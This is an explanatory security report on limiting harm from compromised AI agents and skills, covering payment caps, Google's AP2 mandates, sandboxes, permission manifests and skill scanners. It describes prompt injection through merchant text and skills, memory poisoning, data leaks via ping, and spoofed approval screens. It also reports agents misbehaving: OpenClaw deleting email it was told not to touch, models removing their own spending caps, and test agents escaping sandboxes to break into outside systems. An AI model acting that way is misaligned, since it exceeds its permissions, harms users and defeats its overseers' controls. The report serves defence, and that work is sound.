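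When a company enforces a spending limit on its own servers, an agent can still get past it by impersonating the owner, as it could with Circle's emailed codes. A login saved in the browser might be enough to do this. The company can also remove a protection by mistake, as Bankr did with its block on Grok's replies.

A smart contract can hold the money and release it only on set terms, such as up to $50 a day to listed addresses. The agent gets a key that can request payments, and the owner keeps a separate key that can change the terms. Using separate keys gives no protection if both are on the same laptop. The contract protects only the money it holds, and a flaw in its code may let a thief take all of that money at once.

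### Limits on the account and each payment

The simplest external limit is a nearly empty account. The bookkeeper opens a second account, gives the agent access to only that account and transfers $300 to it each month. The bank refuses payments that the balance can't cover, so a compromised skill can take only what has built up there, plus any overdraft. Automatic top-ups undo much of this protection, because if the bank refills the account whenever it falls below $50, the skill can keep spending until the main account runs out. The login for the main account also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

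A cap on each payment does little without a cap on the total. If the only limit is $50 per payment, an agent could empty a $20,000 account in 400 payments, perhaps within minutes. To enforce a daily cap, the payment service adds each requested payment to what the account has already spent that day and refuses it if the total exceeds the cap.

The service must check and record each payment as a single step. Suppose $100 of the daily cap remains and two requests for $60 arrive together. If the service checks both before recording either, both pass and $120 leaves the account. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, measured this kind of race in the redemption of single-use payment tokens. One process handling requests in turn never accepted a token twice, but two processes did so in 30% of trials with a 0.1-millisecond gap between checking and recording, in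 57% with a 2-millisecond gap, and in every trial when the requests were synchronised. A skill that can send requests in parallel could exploit such a gap deliberately.

An approved-payee list controls where money goes. It is most useful when it ties each supplier to an account number and only the bookkeeper can edit it. The list would then block a payment based on the false note in her agent's memory about a supplier's new bank. But it doesn't prevent bad purchases from approved payees. For example, a skill could order goods from an approved shop and have them sent to the attacker. Marketplaces are a particular problem because approving one may approve every seller on it.

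Stripe's *shared payment tokens* describes tokens for purchases made through AI agents. The agent collects the buyer's payment details and stores them in its Stripe account. For each purchase, it issues a token that sets the currency, maximum amount and expiry time, and sends it to the seller. The seller can charge the token but never sees the card number. Each token works for only one seller and only until it expires, so a thief who copies it can't spend it at another shop. A dishonest seller can still charge the maximum for worthless goods.

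Exchange keys can also be restricted. If the owner creates a key on the exchange's website without the right to withdraw, the exchange refuses any withdrawal requested with it. Such a key still permits ruinous trades, as the inflated-token example showed. Keeping the agent's trading money in a separate sub-account limits these losses. Restricting trading to a few heavily traded currencies, if the exchange allows it, makes it much harder for an attacker to take the other side of a bad trade.

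### Keeping the keys away from the agent

A signing service keeps a wallet's private key on its own systems. The agent sends a request, such as a payment of $5 to a certain address. The service checks the request against its rules and, if it passes, signs the transfer and submits it to the blockchain. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, offers such a wallet. Its *Introducing Agentic Wallets* lists caps per session and per transaction, transaction screening, and private keys that never reach the agent's prompt or model.

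This prevents the worst case in the earlier ranking, a stolen private key, but not misuse of the agent's permission to request signatures. If a skill has the agent request a payment within the caps, the service receives an ordinary request from the right wallet.

The agent must also prove to the service that it may use the wallet, and an attacker could steal that proof instead of the key. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes a similar wallet that stores session data in a file in the user's home folder with restricted permissions. Such permissions normally keep out other accounts on the computer, but a skill runs under the user's own account. If the session data is enough to request payments, a skill that copies the file could request them until the session ends. That is still better than losing the key, because the owner can end a session.

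MetaMask also covers losses of up to $10,000 on transactions that it deems safe, subject to eligibility and other terms. This is closer to insurance than to a spending limit. Anyone relying on this coverage would need to check whether it includes payments that the wallet's own agent requests after being misled by a skill.

### A wallet and a card scheme compared

Coinbase's wallet and Stripe's tokens both keep the underlying secret away from someone, but not from the same party.

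| | Coinbase's agent wallet | Stripe's shared payment tokens |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent spends | Digital dollars in a wallet of its own | The buyer's saved payment method |
| Who never sees the secret | The agent | The seller |
| Limits | Per session and per transaction | One seller, one currency, a maximum and an expiry time |
| How the agent gets access | A one-time code sent by email | A secret key for the agent's Stripe account |
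| Main gap | Repeated payments within the caps | New tokens, if an attacker can issue them |

In Stripe's documents, "the agent" is the whole application that serves the buyer and holds the Stripe account, including its language model. The example request in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* uses that account's secret key and sets the token's maximum and expiry. The token therefore limits the seller strongly but whoever holds the secret key only weakly. A company gets an external limit if it keeps the key on its servers and has ordinary code choose the maximum from the buyer's request. A developer who gives the key to an agent on a laptop does not get this limit, because a compromised skill could issue a larger token for a different seller.

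According to Coinbase, an agent signs in to the company's wallet with an emailed code. If the agent can read the inbox that receives the code, and if each sign-in starts a fresh cap, the most it can spend is the session cap multiplied by the number of sessions. Users also need to know whether the same login can change the caps.

Base's *cdp agentic wallet* describes a wallet packaged as a skill with seven capabilities, including signing in, adding funds, sending money and trading. Once the bookkeeper installs it, any other skill on her laptop can include instructions for the agent to use those functions. Adding funds needs particular care, because a small balance doesn't limit spending if the agent can top it up without her.

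### One purchase through Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses a different problem, which is how a merchant or card company can tell that a person authorised an agent's purchase. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, came out in April 2026 and is built around mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her agent to buy a document scanner and stays at her desk to approve the purchase.

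1. Her shopping agent searches a merchant's catalogue and puts a $180 scanner in the cart.
2. The merchant signs a checkout document that lists the scanner and its price.
3. The agent asks the credential provider, which holds her payment methods, what is available, and picks a card.
4. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment.
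5. A "trusted surface", such as an approval screen, shows her the contents. If she agrees, it starts the signing of both mandates.
6. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment credential.
7. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout, and the payment goes through.
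8. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

Both mandates contain the same value:

*h* = hash(signed checkout)

A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the document changes. If a skill swaps the $180 checkout for a $380 one after step 5, the new document has a different *h*, and the merchant's check fails. The skill can't fix the mismatch by editing a mandate, because the edit would invalidate the signature.

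The bookkeeper can also leave before the agent finds a scanner if she first approves "open" mandates. These name the agent's public key and set constraints, such as a $200 maximum and a list of permitted sellers. When the agent finds a suitable scanner, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant and the credential provider check the purchase against her constraints using ordinary code, without a language model. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

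AP2 seems to rely on the wrong party to keep an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases. The specification forbids the agent to present another mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one. But AP2 also treats any agent as a potential attacker, and a compromised agent can ignore this rule. The protection works only if the merchant and the credential provider also track which mandates they have accepted.

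### What testers found in AP2

The signatures cover the purchase but not the reasoning behind it. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi and colleagues, January 2026) warned that text from an attacker could lead an agent to make a valid transaction that the user didn't want. Louck and colleagues point out that the evidence was thin because it came from ten trials of one shopping task with one model.

Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test on AP2's unmodified sample code by planting text in a merchant's product descriptions. When the text contained instructions, the agent fetched another user's saved payment methods in 90% of trials and produced an altered cart in 56%. No mandate can restrict the payment-method lookup, because it happens before a cart exists. Text without instructions could also steer the agent. For example, when the text claimed that a more expensive product had replaced a discontinued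 cheaper one, the agent chose the expensive one in 73% of trials.

These rates are for Google's small Flash-Lite models after three rounds of improving the wording. The first round achieved only 32% for the lookup and 14% for the cart. The factual claim worked on Claude Opus 5 in about 1% of trials, on GPT-5.5 in 41%, and on two of Google's larger Pro models in more than 60%. Choosing a model carefully would help a user a good deal, but a merchant or card company can't choose the models its customers use.

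AP2 relies on constraints to contain a misled agent. Its sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the constraints empty, and AP2's code reports no violation when the list is empty. The sample agent for autonomous purchases sets a payee list and an amount range. Louck and colleagues applied those two checks to manipulated purchases from 27 models.

| What the merchant's text achieved | Cases | Effect of the constraints |
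|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to the attacker | 634 | The payee list rejected all |
| Raised the price above the listing | 534 | A ceiling at the requested price rejected all |
| Promoted a more expensive product | 567 | A tight ceiling rejected all, while a generous one let them through |
| Added an unrequested item without changing the total | 597 | The ceiling accepted all |

This is good evidence that payee lists and tight caps work when someone fills them in, although the researchers applied the checks to recorded outcomes, not live purchases. They propose catching the added items by comparing each cart line with the listing the agent saw.

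Constraints also depend on the code that enforces them. In July 2026, Louck, at Ariel University in Israel, published a study of flaws that can be exploited whichever model the agent uses. Louck reports 33 across three platforms, including 14 in AP2's sample code. The 14 include a payment token that two simultaneous requests can both redeem, a revoked token that still works because nothing checks for revocation, and a budget calculation that can underflow, or drop below its lowest valid value. Louck demonstrated one of the 14 on a running system, where a merchant's server answered a client that had not logged in, and identified the other 13 only by analyzing the code. Eight of the 14 appear in both the Python and Go versions of the samples, three appear only in the Python version, and three come from the specification.

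One of those three is that AP2 leaves payee constraints unenforced. This is probably consistent with the 634 rejected redirects, although the two seem to conflict. Under the specification, merchants and credential providers must check whatever constraints an open mandate contains, and the payee check works when the mandate has a payee list. But a mandate can be valid without one, so the protection is lost if the developer or the agent omits the list.

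Louck also built PCAT, a program that sits between agents and payment services and inspects their traffic. It stopped the double redemption and the unauthenticated requests, and it blocked none of 10,000 harmless requests. Louck says it doesn't cover six of the AP2 flaws, including the missing payee constraint and the revoked token. Developers have to fix those in the payment software.

Google's reward programme for open-source flaws declined Louck's July reports because of their tier. It later accepted the payment-method leak from the September study as a moderate-severity bug. Neither decision is much evidence about live services. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public AP2 deployment to examine and built their own testbed. The flaws therefore matter most to developers who copy the samples. Those developers have reason to act quickly, because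 Louck scheduled the release of the exploit code for 4 October 2026.

### Asking a person to approve

A person can catch some purchases that pass every automatic check. Louck, Dvir and Stulman tested 68 carts in which a merchant's claim had steered the agent to a more expensive product. Their cart checks correctly accepted all 68 because each contained a real product at its listed price. A rule that asks the user whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match flagged all 68. When asked, the bookkeeper can say whether her firm needs the better scanner, which can't be determined from a signed mandate.

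A user's approval gives little protection if the approval screen misleads her. Aviv and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A separate component of the agent checks proposed mandates against the user's request, but a prompt update has made it more tolerant of exceptions. The merchant states in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. The agent copies this into the mandate. The approval screen omits nothing, but it gives the expected cost as $50 and describes the rest as "headroom", so the user agrees. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid.

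Aviv and colleagues propose that the screen show the exact maximum and state plainly when a mandate doesn't restrict the payee. It should reject a maximum above the user's limit and sign only the data it displayed. If a mandate allows repeated payments, the screen should also show how often the agent can pay and until when. For a bank transfer, the bookkeeper needs to see the destination account and whether she has paid it before, because a fraudulent invoice would use a familiar supplier's name.

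AP2 requires the trusted surface to run without a language model. A chat message in which the agent summarises a payment and asks for approval doesn't meet this standard, since a compromised skill can influence the summary. A trusted surface without a language model can still fail. Aviv and colleagues describe cases where the displayed summary differs from the signed data, and others where an attacker takes over the approval screen and the user approves a decoy while her signature is applied to the real mandate. A skill with administrator rights on a laptop could also alter the approval window. A banking app on the bookkeeper's phone is safer, provided the bank sends the payment details directly to the app and the agent can't operate the phone.

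The harder problem is how often the agent asks for approval. If it makes 40 payments a month and one a year is fraudulent, the bookkeeper will approve hundreds of honest payments for every one she should refuse, and she will probably stop reading the requests. If the agent asked only about new payees, payments above a set amount and changes to the limits, she would get a handful of requests a month. An attacker could then avoid review by staying below the threshold and paying a listed supplier, so the daily cap and the payee list still have to limit the payments she doesn't review.

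Stating a budget can prevent many of these interruptions. Louck and colleagues also tested the price rule on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It interrupted all 16 that gave no budget and none of the eight that gave one. The rule never triggers when a merchant promotes an unsuitable product at the lowest price.

The study had no human participants, so these figures show how often the rule would trigger an approval request, but not how often people would read it. Measuring that would require giving people weeks of ordinary payments to approve, mixed with a few altered ones, and counting how many of the altered payments they refuse.

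## Limiting what a skill can run and write

A payee list and a daily cap do not stop a skill from adding a startup item to the computer or a false note to the agent's memory. Preventing those changes requires limiting what the skill can run and write. These limits follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The invoice skill needs only to write to one folder and run one script, but it inherits all the permissions of the bookkeeper's account.

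### What a permission declaration does

The Agent Skills specification has one field for permissions, allowed-tools. It defines the field as a list of "pre-approved tools the skill may use", although the name suggests a restriction, and marks it experimental. Willison (2025), a programmer who reviewed the specification when it came out, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" and quoted its warning that support for allowed-tools may vary between agents.

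In Claude Code, the field only removes confirmation prompts, and Anthropic states that it "does not restrict which tools are available". Leaving the field empty is therefore safer for the bookkeeper than filling it in, although any approval the field grants ends when she sends her next message.

Claude Code has another field, disallowed-tools, that does remove tools while the skill is active. An honest author could use it to block web access and prevent accidents. But a malicious author would leave it out, and an attacker who took over an honest author's account could delete it. The restriction also ends when the user sends their next message.

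The user's own settings are more reliable because the skill's author does not write them. In Claude Code, the bookkeeper can allow or deny each skill by name, but this only controls whether Claude can invoke the skill, not what it does afterwards. She can also deny a tool, which applies to every skill. Another setting disables the feature that lets skills run commands before the model sees their text, which Datadog Security Labs used in its token theft test. Codex has a separate category of approval prompts for skill scripts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and a user can have Codex reject them all automatically.

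None of these settings gives each skill its own enforced set of permissions. In Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, the documented sandbox limits belong to the agent or its session. If the bookkeeper has *n* skills and skill *i* needs the permissions *Nᵢ*, the agent's limits have to allow

*N* = *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Nₙ*

and every skill gets all of *N*. If one skill sorts invoices and another reads bank balances online, the invoice skill can reach the bank too. The practical remedy is to use a separate agent for each sensitive job, so that *N* stays small.

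### OWASP's permission manifest

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has proposed a stronger kind of declaration. Its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), at version 0.5 in June, ranks over-privileged skills third and rates the risk high. It attributes the risk to the lack of a manifest system and to users who accept every permission without review. It also cites a case that involved no attacker. Summer Yue of Meta asked OpenClaw to review her inbox without taking any action, and OpenClaw deleted large amounts of her email.

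OWASP proposes that each skill declare in a manifest the files, network access, shell commands and tools it needs, and that platforms reject skills without one. For network access, the manifest would name specific domains rather than simply allow or deny all access. Any request to write to SOUL.md, MEMORY.md or AGENTS.md would get extra review. Each skill would have its own credentials. Testers would compare the manifest with the skill's behaviour in a sandbox, and the agent's software would enforce the manifest while the skill runs.

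Unless a skill's declared limits are enforced, they are only a promise by its author. OWASP describes a skill that declares no network access but whose script contacts an outside server. Enforcement would block that connection. Pandey and colleagues found that most existing tool lists understate what their skills can do.

A manifest can be accurate and still allow too much. One of OWASP's samples lets a backup skill read files and make outbound connections without naming any folder or domain, and an attacker would need the same two permissions to steal data. Another sample, for Claude Code, includes a list of permissions and a switch for sandboxed execution. Anthropic's table of supported fields has neither, so a developer who copies the sample shouldn't expect those fields to provide any protection.

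Credentials can enforce some limits without a manifest. OWASP warns that a prompt injection could make a skill meant to read a database delete from it, because the permission check covers the tool call and not the intent behind it. This can happen only if the skill's credential allows deletion as well as reading. With a read-only account, the database would reject the deletion whatever the intent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar arrangement for Claude Code on the web. The real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a narrower credential. A proxy (a program that relays traffic) checks each request, for example to make sure the agent changes only the configured branch, and then adds the real token.

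### The user account and the sandbox

The operating system's user accounts are the outermost layer of protection. An ordinary account without administrator rights usually prevents a skill from installing a service or turning off the firewall, but not from adding login items, scheduling jobs or changing shell settings. Giving the agent its own account is better because the bookkeeper's files and startup items then belong to a different account, though she would have to put the invoices in a folder that both accounts can open. Microsoft went further with OpenClaw, warning in February 2026 that the software "is not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation", according to OWASP.

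A sandbox restricts individual programs running under an account. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or make a connection and refuses those outside the permitted set. The same limits apply to any program that a sandboxed program starts. This matters for skills because the model often runs scripts it has not read.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains why limits on files and on the network depend on each other. A compromised agent with network access could send out the user's login keys, and one that could write anywhere could alter the system to regain network access. The weakest default in Claude Code's sandbox is that commands inside it can read almost the whole computer. They could read a wallet's recovery phrase in the bookkeeper's documents folder until she blocked access to it. OpenAI says Codex also lets users block reading of chosen files, such as local secrets.

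### Startup locations and the agent's own files

A short list of writable folders already excludes most startup locations. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* adds a list of paths that no user setting can make writable. This second list covers shell settings, SSH login keys and Git hooks, which are commands that the version control program Git runs at certain events.

Protecting the agent's own files is harder because some of them are in its working folder. Codex makes three folders inside the workspace read-only, including .codex and .agents, which hold project settings and skills. The list doesn't include AGENTS.md, so a skill could still add a standing instruction to that file. Docker's sandbox for agents makes the shared skills folder read-only by default, but the agent can change hidden files, build scripts and Git hooks in the workspace.

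In Claude Code, the settings file needs the most protection. According to Anthropic, command hooks run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, so a skill that adds a hook to the settings can run a program without the sandbox's restrictions. This is how project-init persisted. Claude's built-in editing tool also works outside the sandbox, but it follows the user's permission rules. A permission rule that denies edits to the settings file is therefore better than a sandbox rule alone, because it blocks the editing tool and the sandbox also applies it to the commands it runs. The same approach works for CLAUDE.md and memory files.

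The SpAIware attack shows why memory belongs on the list. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, describes how hidden text in a document or on a website led ChatGPT's Mac app to save a malicious memory. The app then sent all the user's later conversations to the attacker's server inside the addresses of invisible images. Blocking the write to memory would have prevented this. So would a network list, since the app could contact any server whether or not the user's request called for it.

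### Network access and scheduled tasks

An outbound network list limits programs to contacting the domains on it. Codex turns off network access for commands by default. Turning it on gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate setting that limits traffic to chosen domains. With its sandbox on, Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain.

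These lists control where data goes but not what it contains. Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as github.com can leave a path for leaking data, and that the built-in filter doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Classifying commands as safe is also a poor substitute for controlling connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in which Claude Code could leak API keys through ping, a command that tests connections. Claude Code required approval for many commands that send data out, but mistakenly let ping run without it. The keys could be sent in the request that looks up a server's address.

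Scheduled tasks need their own approval because they run when nobody is watching. OWASP notes that OpenClaw skills can schedule jobs without any permission scope of their own. A useful approval screen would show what the task runs, how often and until when. Any change to these details or to the task's instruction file should require new approval, since otherwise a skill could get a harmless task approved and rewrite it later.

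In Claude Code, if a skill's author allows only the user to start it, scheduled tasks can't run it. Anthropic's cloud routines start each run in a new remote session and don't load skills from the personal folder on the user's computer, so a skill planted there wouldn't affect them. Scheduled tasks in the desktop app run locally, so they do load those skills.

### Default settings in three agents

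How many of these layers a new user gets depends on the agent.

| | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox before any setup | Off for the user's main session | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | A separate workspace | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user added | The working folder and temporary folders |
| What can run outside it | The main OpenClaw process and tools with elevated access | File tools, hooks and local MCP servers | Commands that the user or a rule allows out |

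OpenClaw's documentation, as quoted by OWASP, says that in the main session "tools run on the host" and the agent has full access. OpenClaw offers a mode that sandboxes only other sessions, including group chats and channels, so it protects the user more from strangers in a group chat than from a skill she runs in the main session. According to OpenClaw, each sandboxed session by default gets its own container, with no access to the user's real workspace.

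Turning on Claude Code's sandbox doesn't guarantee that every command runs inside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it, and it does the same on Windows unless the user works inside a Linux layer. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside. In the ordinary mode, the user must approve the retry unless an earlier rule already allows the command. A user who depends on the sandbox should change two settings, one to turn off these retries and one to make Claude Code quit if the sandbox can't start.

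As of June 2026, Codex had the safest defaults of the three. It asked before editing outside the workspace or using the network, and it recommended starting in read-only mode in folders without version control. The bookkeeper's invoice folder probably has no version control, so in that mode she would have to approve renaming files or switch modes. OpenAI also provided an option that removed the sandbox and all approvals at once. It labeled the option "not recommended", but someone tired of approval prompts might still use it.

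### The invoice skill under these limits

For the strictest practical setup, the bookkeeper creates a separate account and an agent whose only skill is invoice-sorter. She puts copies of the invoices in the agent's working folder and keeps the originals elsewhere.

| Layer | Setting | What it keeps from the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Account | No administrator rights, and used only by this agent | Services and her own startup items |
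| Reading | The invoices, the skill's folder and the programs its script needs | Saved logins, wallet files and bank records |
| Writing | The folder of copies | Startup items, scheduled jobs and login keys |
| Agent's own files | Settings, instructions and skills read-only, with memory off | Hooks and planted notes |
| Network | None for commands, with web and email tools denied | Ways to send invoices out or fetch new instructions |
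| Scheduling | None | Runs while she is away |

The agent still has to send text to the company that runs its model, so the invoices do leave the laptop in that sense.

A compromised version of the skill could delete or scramble every copy in the folder. It could also change the bank details on a supplier's invoice and return a normal summary. Neither action would break a rule, because the skill is meant to write to that folder. If the bookkeeper paid from the altered copy, the money would go to the attacker, unless her bank checked the account number against a payee list. The skill could also hide an instruction in a file for another of her agents to read. An agent that makes payments should therefore treat this folder as untrusted, even though the files come from her own laptop.

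The skill could also request internet access, supposedly to check tax numbers, and she might agree. Or it could list a program as a false prerequisite, as most of the malicious ClawHub skills did. The sandbox restricts that program if the agent installs it, but if she installs it herself from her usual account, it runs outside all these layers.

### What the limits cost

Many legitimate skills need the powers that these layers remove. The server migration skill that Snyk flagged restarts services with administrator rights, so it would fail almost immediately under these limits. Infrastructure work is also the largest category on skills.sh.

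Claude Code lets users exempt particular commands from the sandbox, but Anthropic warns that some programs take instructions from a file in the working folder. If the agent can edit that file, exempting the program lets the agent run whatever it writes there with the user's full access. It is usually safer to run an administration skill on a separate machine that the owner can rebuild and that holds no unrelated credentials. A separate machine doesn't help when the job is to repair a live server, so an administrator has to grant access for that job, watch the privileged steps and withdraw the access afterwards.

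Similarly, blocking the agent from writing to its memory prevents an attacker from planting a false bank account there, but it also prevents the agent from remembering when the firm's tax year ends. A workable compromise is to let the agent propose notes and have the bookkeeper accept or reject them once a week. Payee and bank details should stay out of memory altogether, since the bank's payee list is a better place for them.

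A user can run all of Claude Code in one sandbox, including its hooks and file tools. But Anthropic's *sandbox environments* tells users who do this to allow writing to the agent's configuration folder, which holds its settings. A planted hook could then remain after the session, although it would run inside the sandbox. This seems better than leaving hooks outside, because it limits what a planted hook can do, but it doesn't stop someone from planting one.

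A more ambitious approach is to track where each piece of text came from. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a system that attaches mandatory labels to information, as some high-security operating systems do to files. A note based on an email would then still count as a stranger's text when the agent loaded it a month later.

Labels are hard to use because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains, the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. Labels then build up until they no longer distinguish anything. If the agent wrote the bookkeeper's note about the tax year in a session where it also read an invoice, the note would get the same untrusted label as an attacker's note.

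### Security outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general case for such limits. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and having a small set of trusted components enforce the rules. One of them, the reference monitor, checks every action before it happens, and the model must be unable to change or bypass it. An external spending limit applies the same idea to money.

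The researchers support their position with eleven real attacks on agents and identify the security principles that failed in each. Their table lists least privilege as failing in six, though their description of SpAIware would make it seven. Secure information flow, which means keeping data from reaching places it shouldn't, failed in all eleven. This suggests that narrow permissions alone aren't enough, because an agent can leak data through access that its task requires. But the researchers chose the attacks and diagnosed them afterwards, and they did not build the defences to test whether they would have worked.

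The main alternative is to make models better at resisting attacks, and there is good evidence that this helps. In the Circle wallet tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never removed its spending cap, while nine other models each removed theirs at least once. A careful model might also notice that an invoice's bank details have been altered, which fixed rules such as file permissions can't detect because they can't judge meaning. The position paper accepts that model defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that system controls take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

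The paper objects to relying on the model alone, because instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous and a model may refuse a harmful action in one run and take it in the next. It adds that attackers repeatedly defeated similar defences for image recognition models. In Datadog Security Labs' test, the model refused to help, but the token had already leaked, and better judgement by the model would not have prevented that. The two approaches work best together, with the system blocking actions no invoice skill should ever take and the model watching for misuse of the actions it still allows.

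Some critics doubt that a sandbox can contain a capable model at all. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents internally with some of the models' safeguards turned off. No outside attacker was directing the agents, but they used a shared service for downloading software packages to reach the internet and communicate between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

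The position paper replies that this sandbox violated the principles it recommends. The package service could make connections that the agents could not, and agents in different sandboxes could all write to it. This diagnosis seems correct, but almost any escape could be explained in the same way afterwards, so it doesn't show that developers can find such gaps in advance. The researchers acknowledge that finding them is difficult when a sandbox relies on large, general-purpose services. That difficulty is a reason for the bookkeeper to keep the invoice skill from connecting to any other service.

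Someone also has to write the rules that the reference monitor enforces. The researchers contrast agents with phone apps, which usually have a fixed purpose and a developer who can list the permissions they need. An agent's task can be anything the user types, and nobody yet has a reliable way to turn such requests into formal rules. Skills are closer to phone apps in this respect. Invoice-sorter has one purpose and an author, so its permissions are much easier to list than the whole agent's.

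Enforcing these limits separately for each skill is harder. An operating system can restrict a skill's script because the script is a separate program. It can't determine which skill's instructions led the model to take an action, because all the instructions are in the same context. Claude Code can already run a skill in a subagent, a helper with its own context and set of tools, which would solve much of this problem. But the skill's author currently decides whether to use a subagent and which type. The user or the platform would have to make that choice for subagents to protect against a malicious skill.

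## Reviewing, updating and removing skills

Agents don't yet enforce separate limits for each skill, so the bookkeeper's safety also depends on which skills she installs, which versions she runs and how she removes a harmful one. Scanners can help her choose, but less than you would expect from their test scores.

### What scanners catch

Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench to test scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. A language model wrote 3,214 of the malicious skills, 703 came from ClawHub, and 27 came from scanners' own test files. The benign skills were among ClawHub's most downloaded and had passed its screening. The researchers tested 12 configurations of skill scanners, running two scanners with and without a language model.

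Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Scanner | Recall | False alarms (of 4,000) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 | 88.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 | 85.6% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 80.7% |
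| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 43.8% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 35.5% |

F1 is a crude guide for choosing a scanner. A scanner that flagged every skill in the benchmark would score about 66%, well above Snyk's score, even though its warnings would be useless.

Malicious skills also make up a far larger share of the benchmark than of a registry. Suppose 190 of 10,000 skills are malicious, roughly the rate that Snyk's confirmed cases imply. At the benchmark's error rates, Sentry's scanner would flag 187 of them along with about 2,300 harmless skills, so a flagged skill would have a 7.5% chance of being malicious. VirusTotal would flag about 41 malicious skills and 10 harmless ones, so its warnings would usually be right, but it would miss 149 malicious skills.

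Most scanners do worse when an attack consists of instructions to the agent instead of code. Recall falls from 99.2% on malicious code to 74.8% on prompt injection for AI-Infra-Guard, and from 96.5% to 83.1% for Cisco's scanner. Both do worst on instructions that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers, catching only about a third of them. A skill that has the agent misreport the bank details on an invoice would be one example.

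The paper's abstract says the strongest scanner "collapses" on prompt injection, but its results show Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of those attacks. However, the benchmark may make such attacks look easier to catch than they are. Guo and colleagues kept a generated prompt injection only if the test agent visibly obeyed it or recognised it, which excluded 414 of 1,714 candidates. Many of those probably just failed, but the filter would also have excluded any instruction whose effects were too subtle for the checking model to notice.

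Security tools designed for other purposes don't reliably detect malicious skills. The researchers tried five scanners for software packages and six defences against prompt injection. One of the defences flagged every skill, benign or malicious, and another caught only 12.9% of the malicious ones. Combining the scanners with the defences didn't solve the problem, because neither checks whether a skill's code and instructions make sense for its advertised task.

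### Why tests on real samples can mislead

The ranking of scanners changes when they are tested only on malicious skills that attackers actually published. On the 703 skills from ClawHub, VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% to 87.9% and Snyk's from 28.7% to 77.2%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls from 86.6% to 74.0%.

The sample is narrow because two accounts published most of it and 609 of the 703 skills deliver malware. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware but only three of the 33 that steal credentials. The collection started from reported skills, so antivirus companies may have added some of the files to their lists before the test.

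The results on real samples still show which scanners would have caught the campaigns of early 2026. They do not reliably predict which scanners would catch an attacker who uses a different method, such as planting a note in the agent's memory.

### False alarms and confirmed cases

Scanners disagree about which skills are dangerous. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that the registries' scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The paper also compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

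The researchers suspected that many of the alarms were false because the scanners had checked each skill without the rest of its project. A skill that restarts servers, for example, seems less alarming in a server management project. They sampled skills that two scanners had rated as serious risks and used a language model to compare each one with the documentation and code in its GitHub repository. Only 15 of the 2,887 skill-repository pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

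The 0.52% figure is a share of flagged pairs, not the share of all skills that are malicious. The study left out ClawHub, whose skills have no repository to compare. To check the method, two reviewers examined 18 repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but with a sample that small, the true rate of malicious repositories could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, found many more real threats among the skills flagged by their scanner, MalSkills, which traces how the files in a skill work together. In one of their examples, three files that could each pass as ordinary troubleshooting work together to steal the user's cloud credentials. The instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic report, a settings file adds the credentials to it, and a script uploads the result.

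The MalSkills scanner checked 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620. The researchers reviewed all 620 by hand and confirmed 400 (65%) as malicious, though the registries had not yet confirmed these findings. On the researchers' test set, where half the skills were malicious, 95% of its warnings were correct. A lower rate would be expected in the registries if malicious skills are rare there.

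The two studies are compatible because MalSkills flagged only 0.4% of the skills it scanned, while Holzbauer and colleagues started with alarms on a much larger share. They also left out ClawHub, which supplied 230 of the 400 confirmed cases in the MalSkills study. Some malicious skills have passed registry scans, since 262 of the 400 were in registries that run or publish their own security checks.

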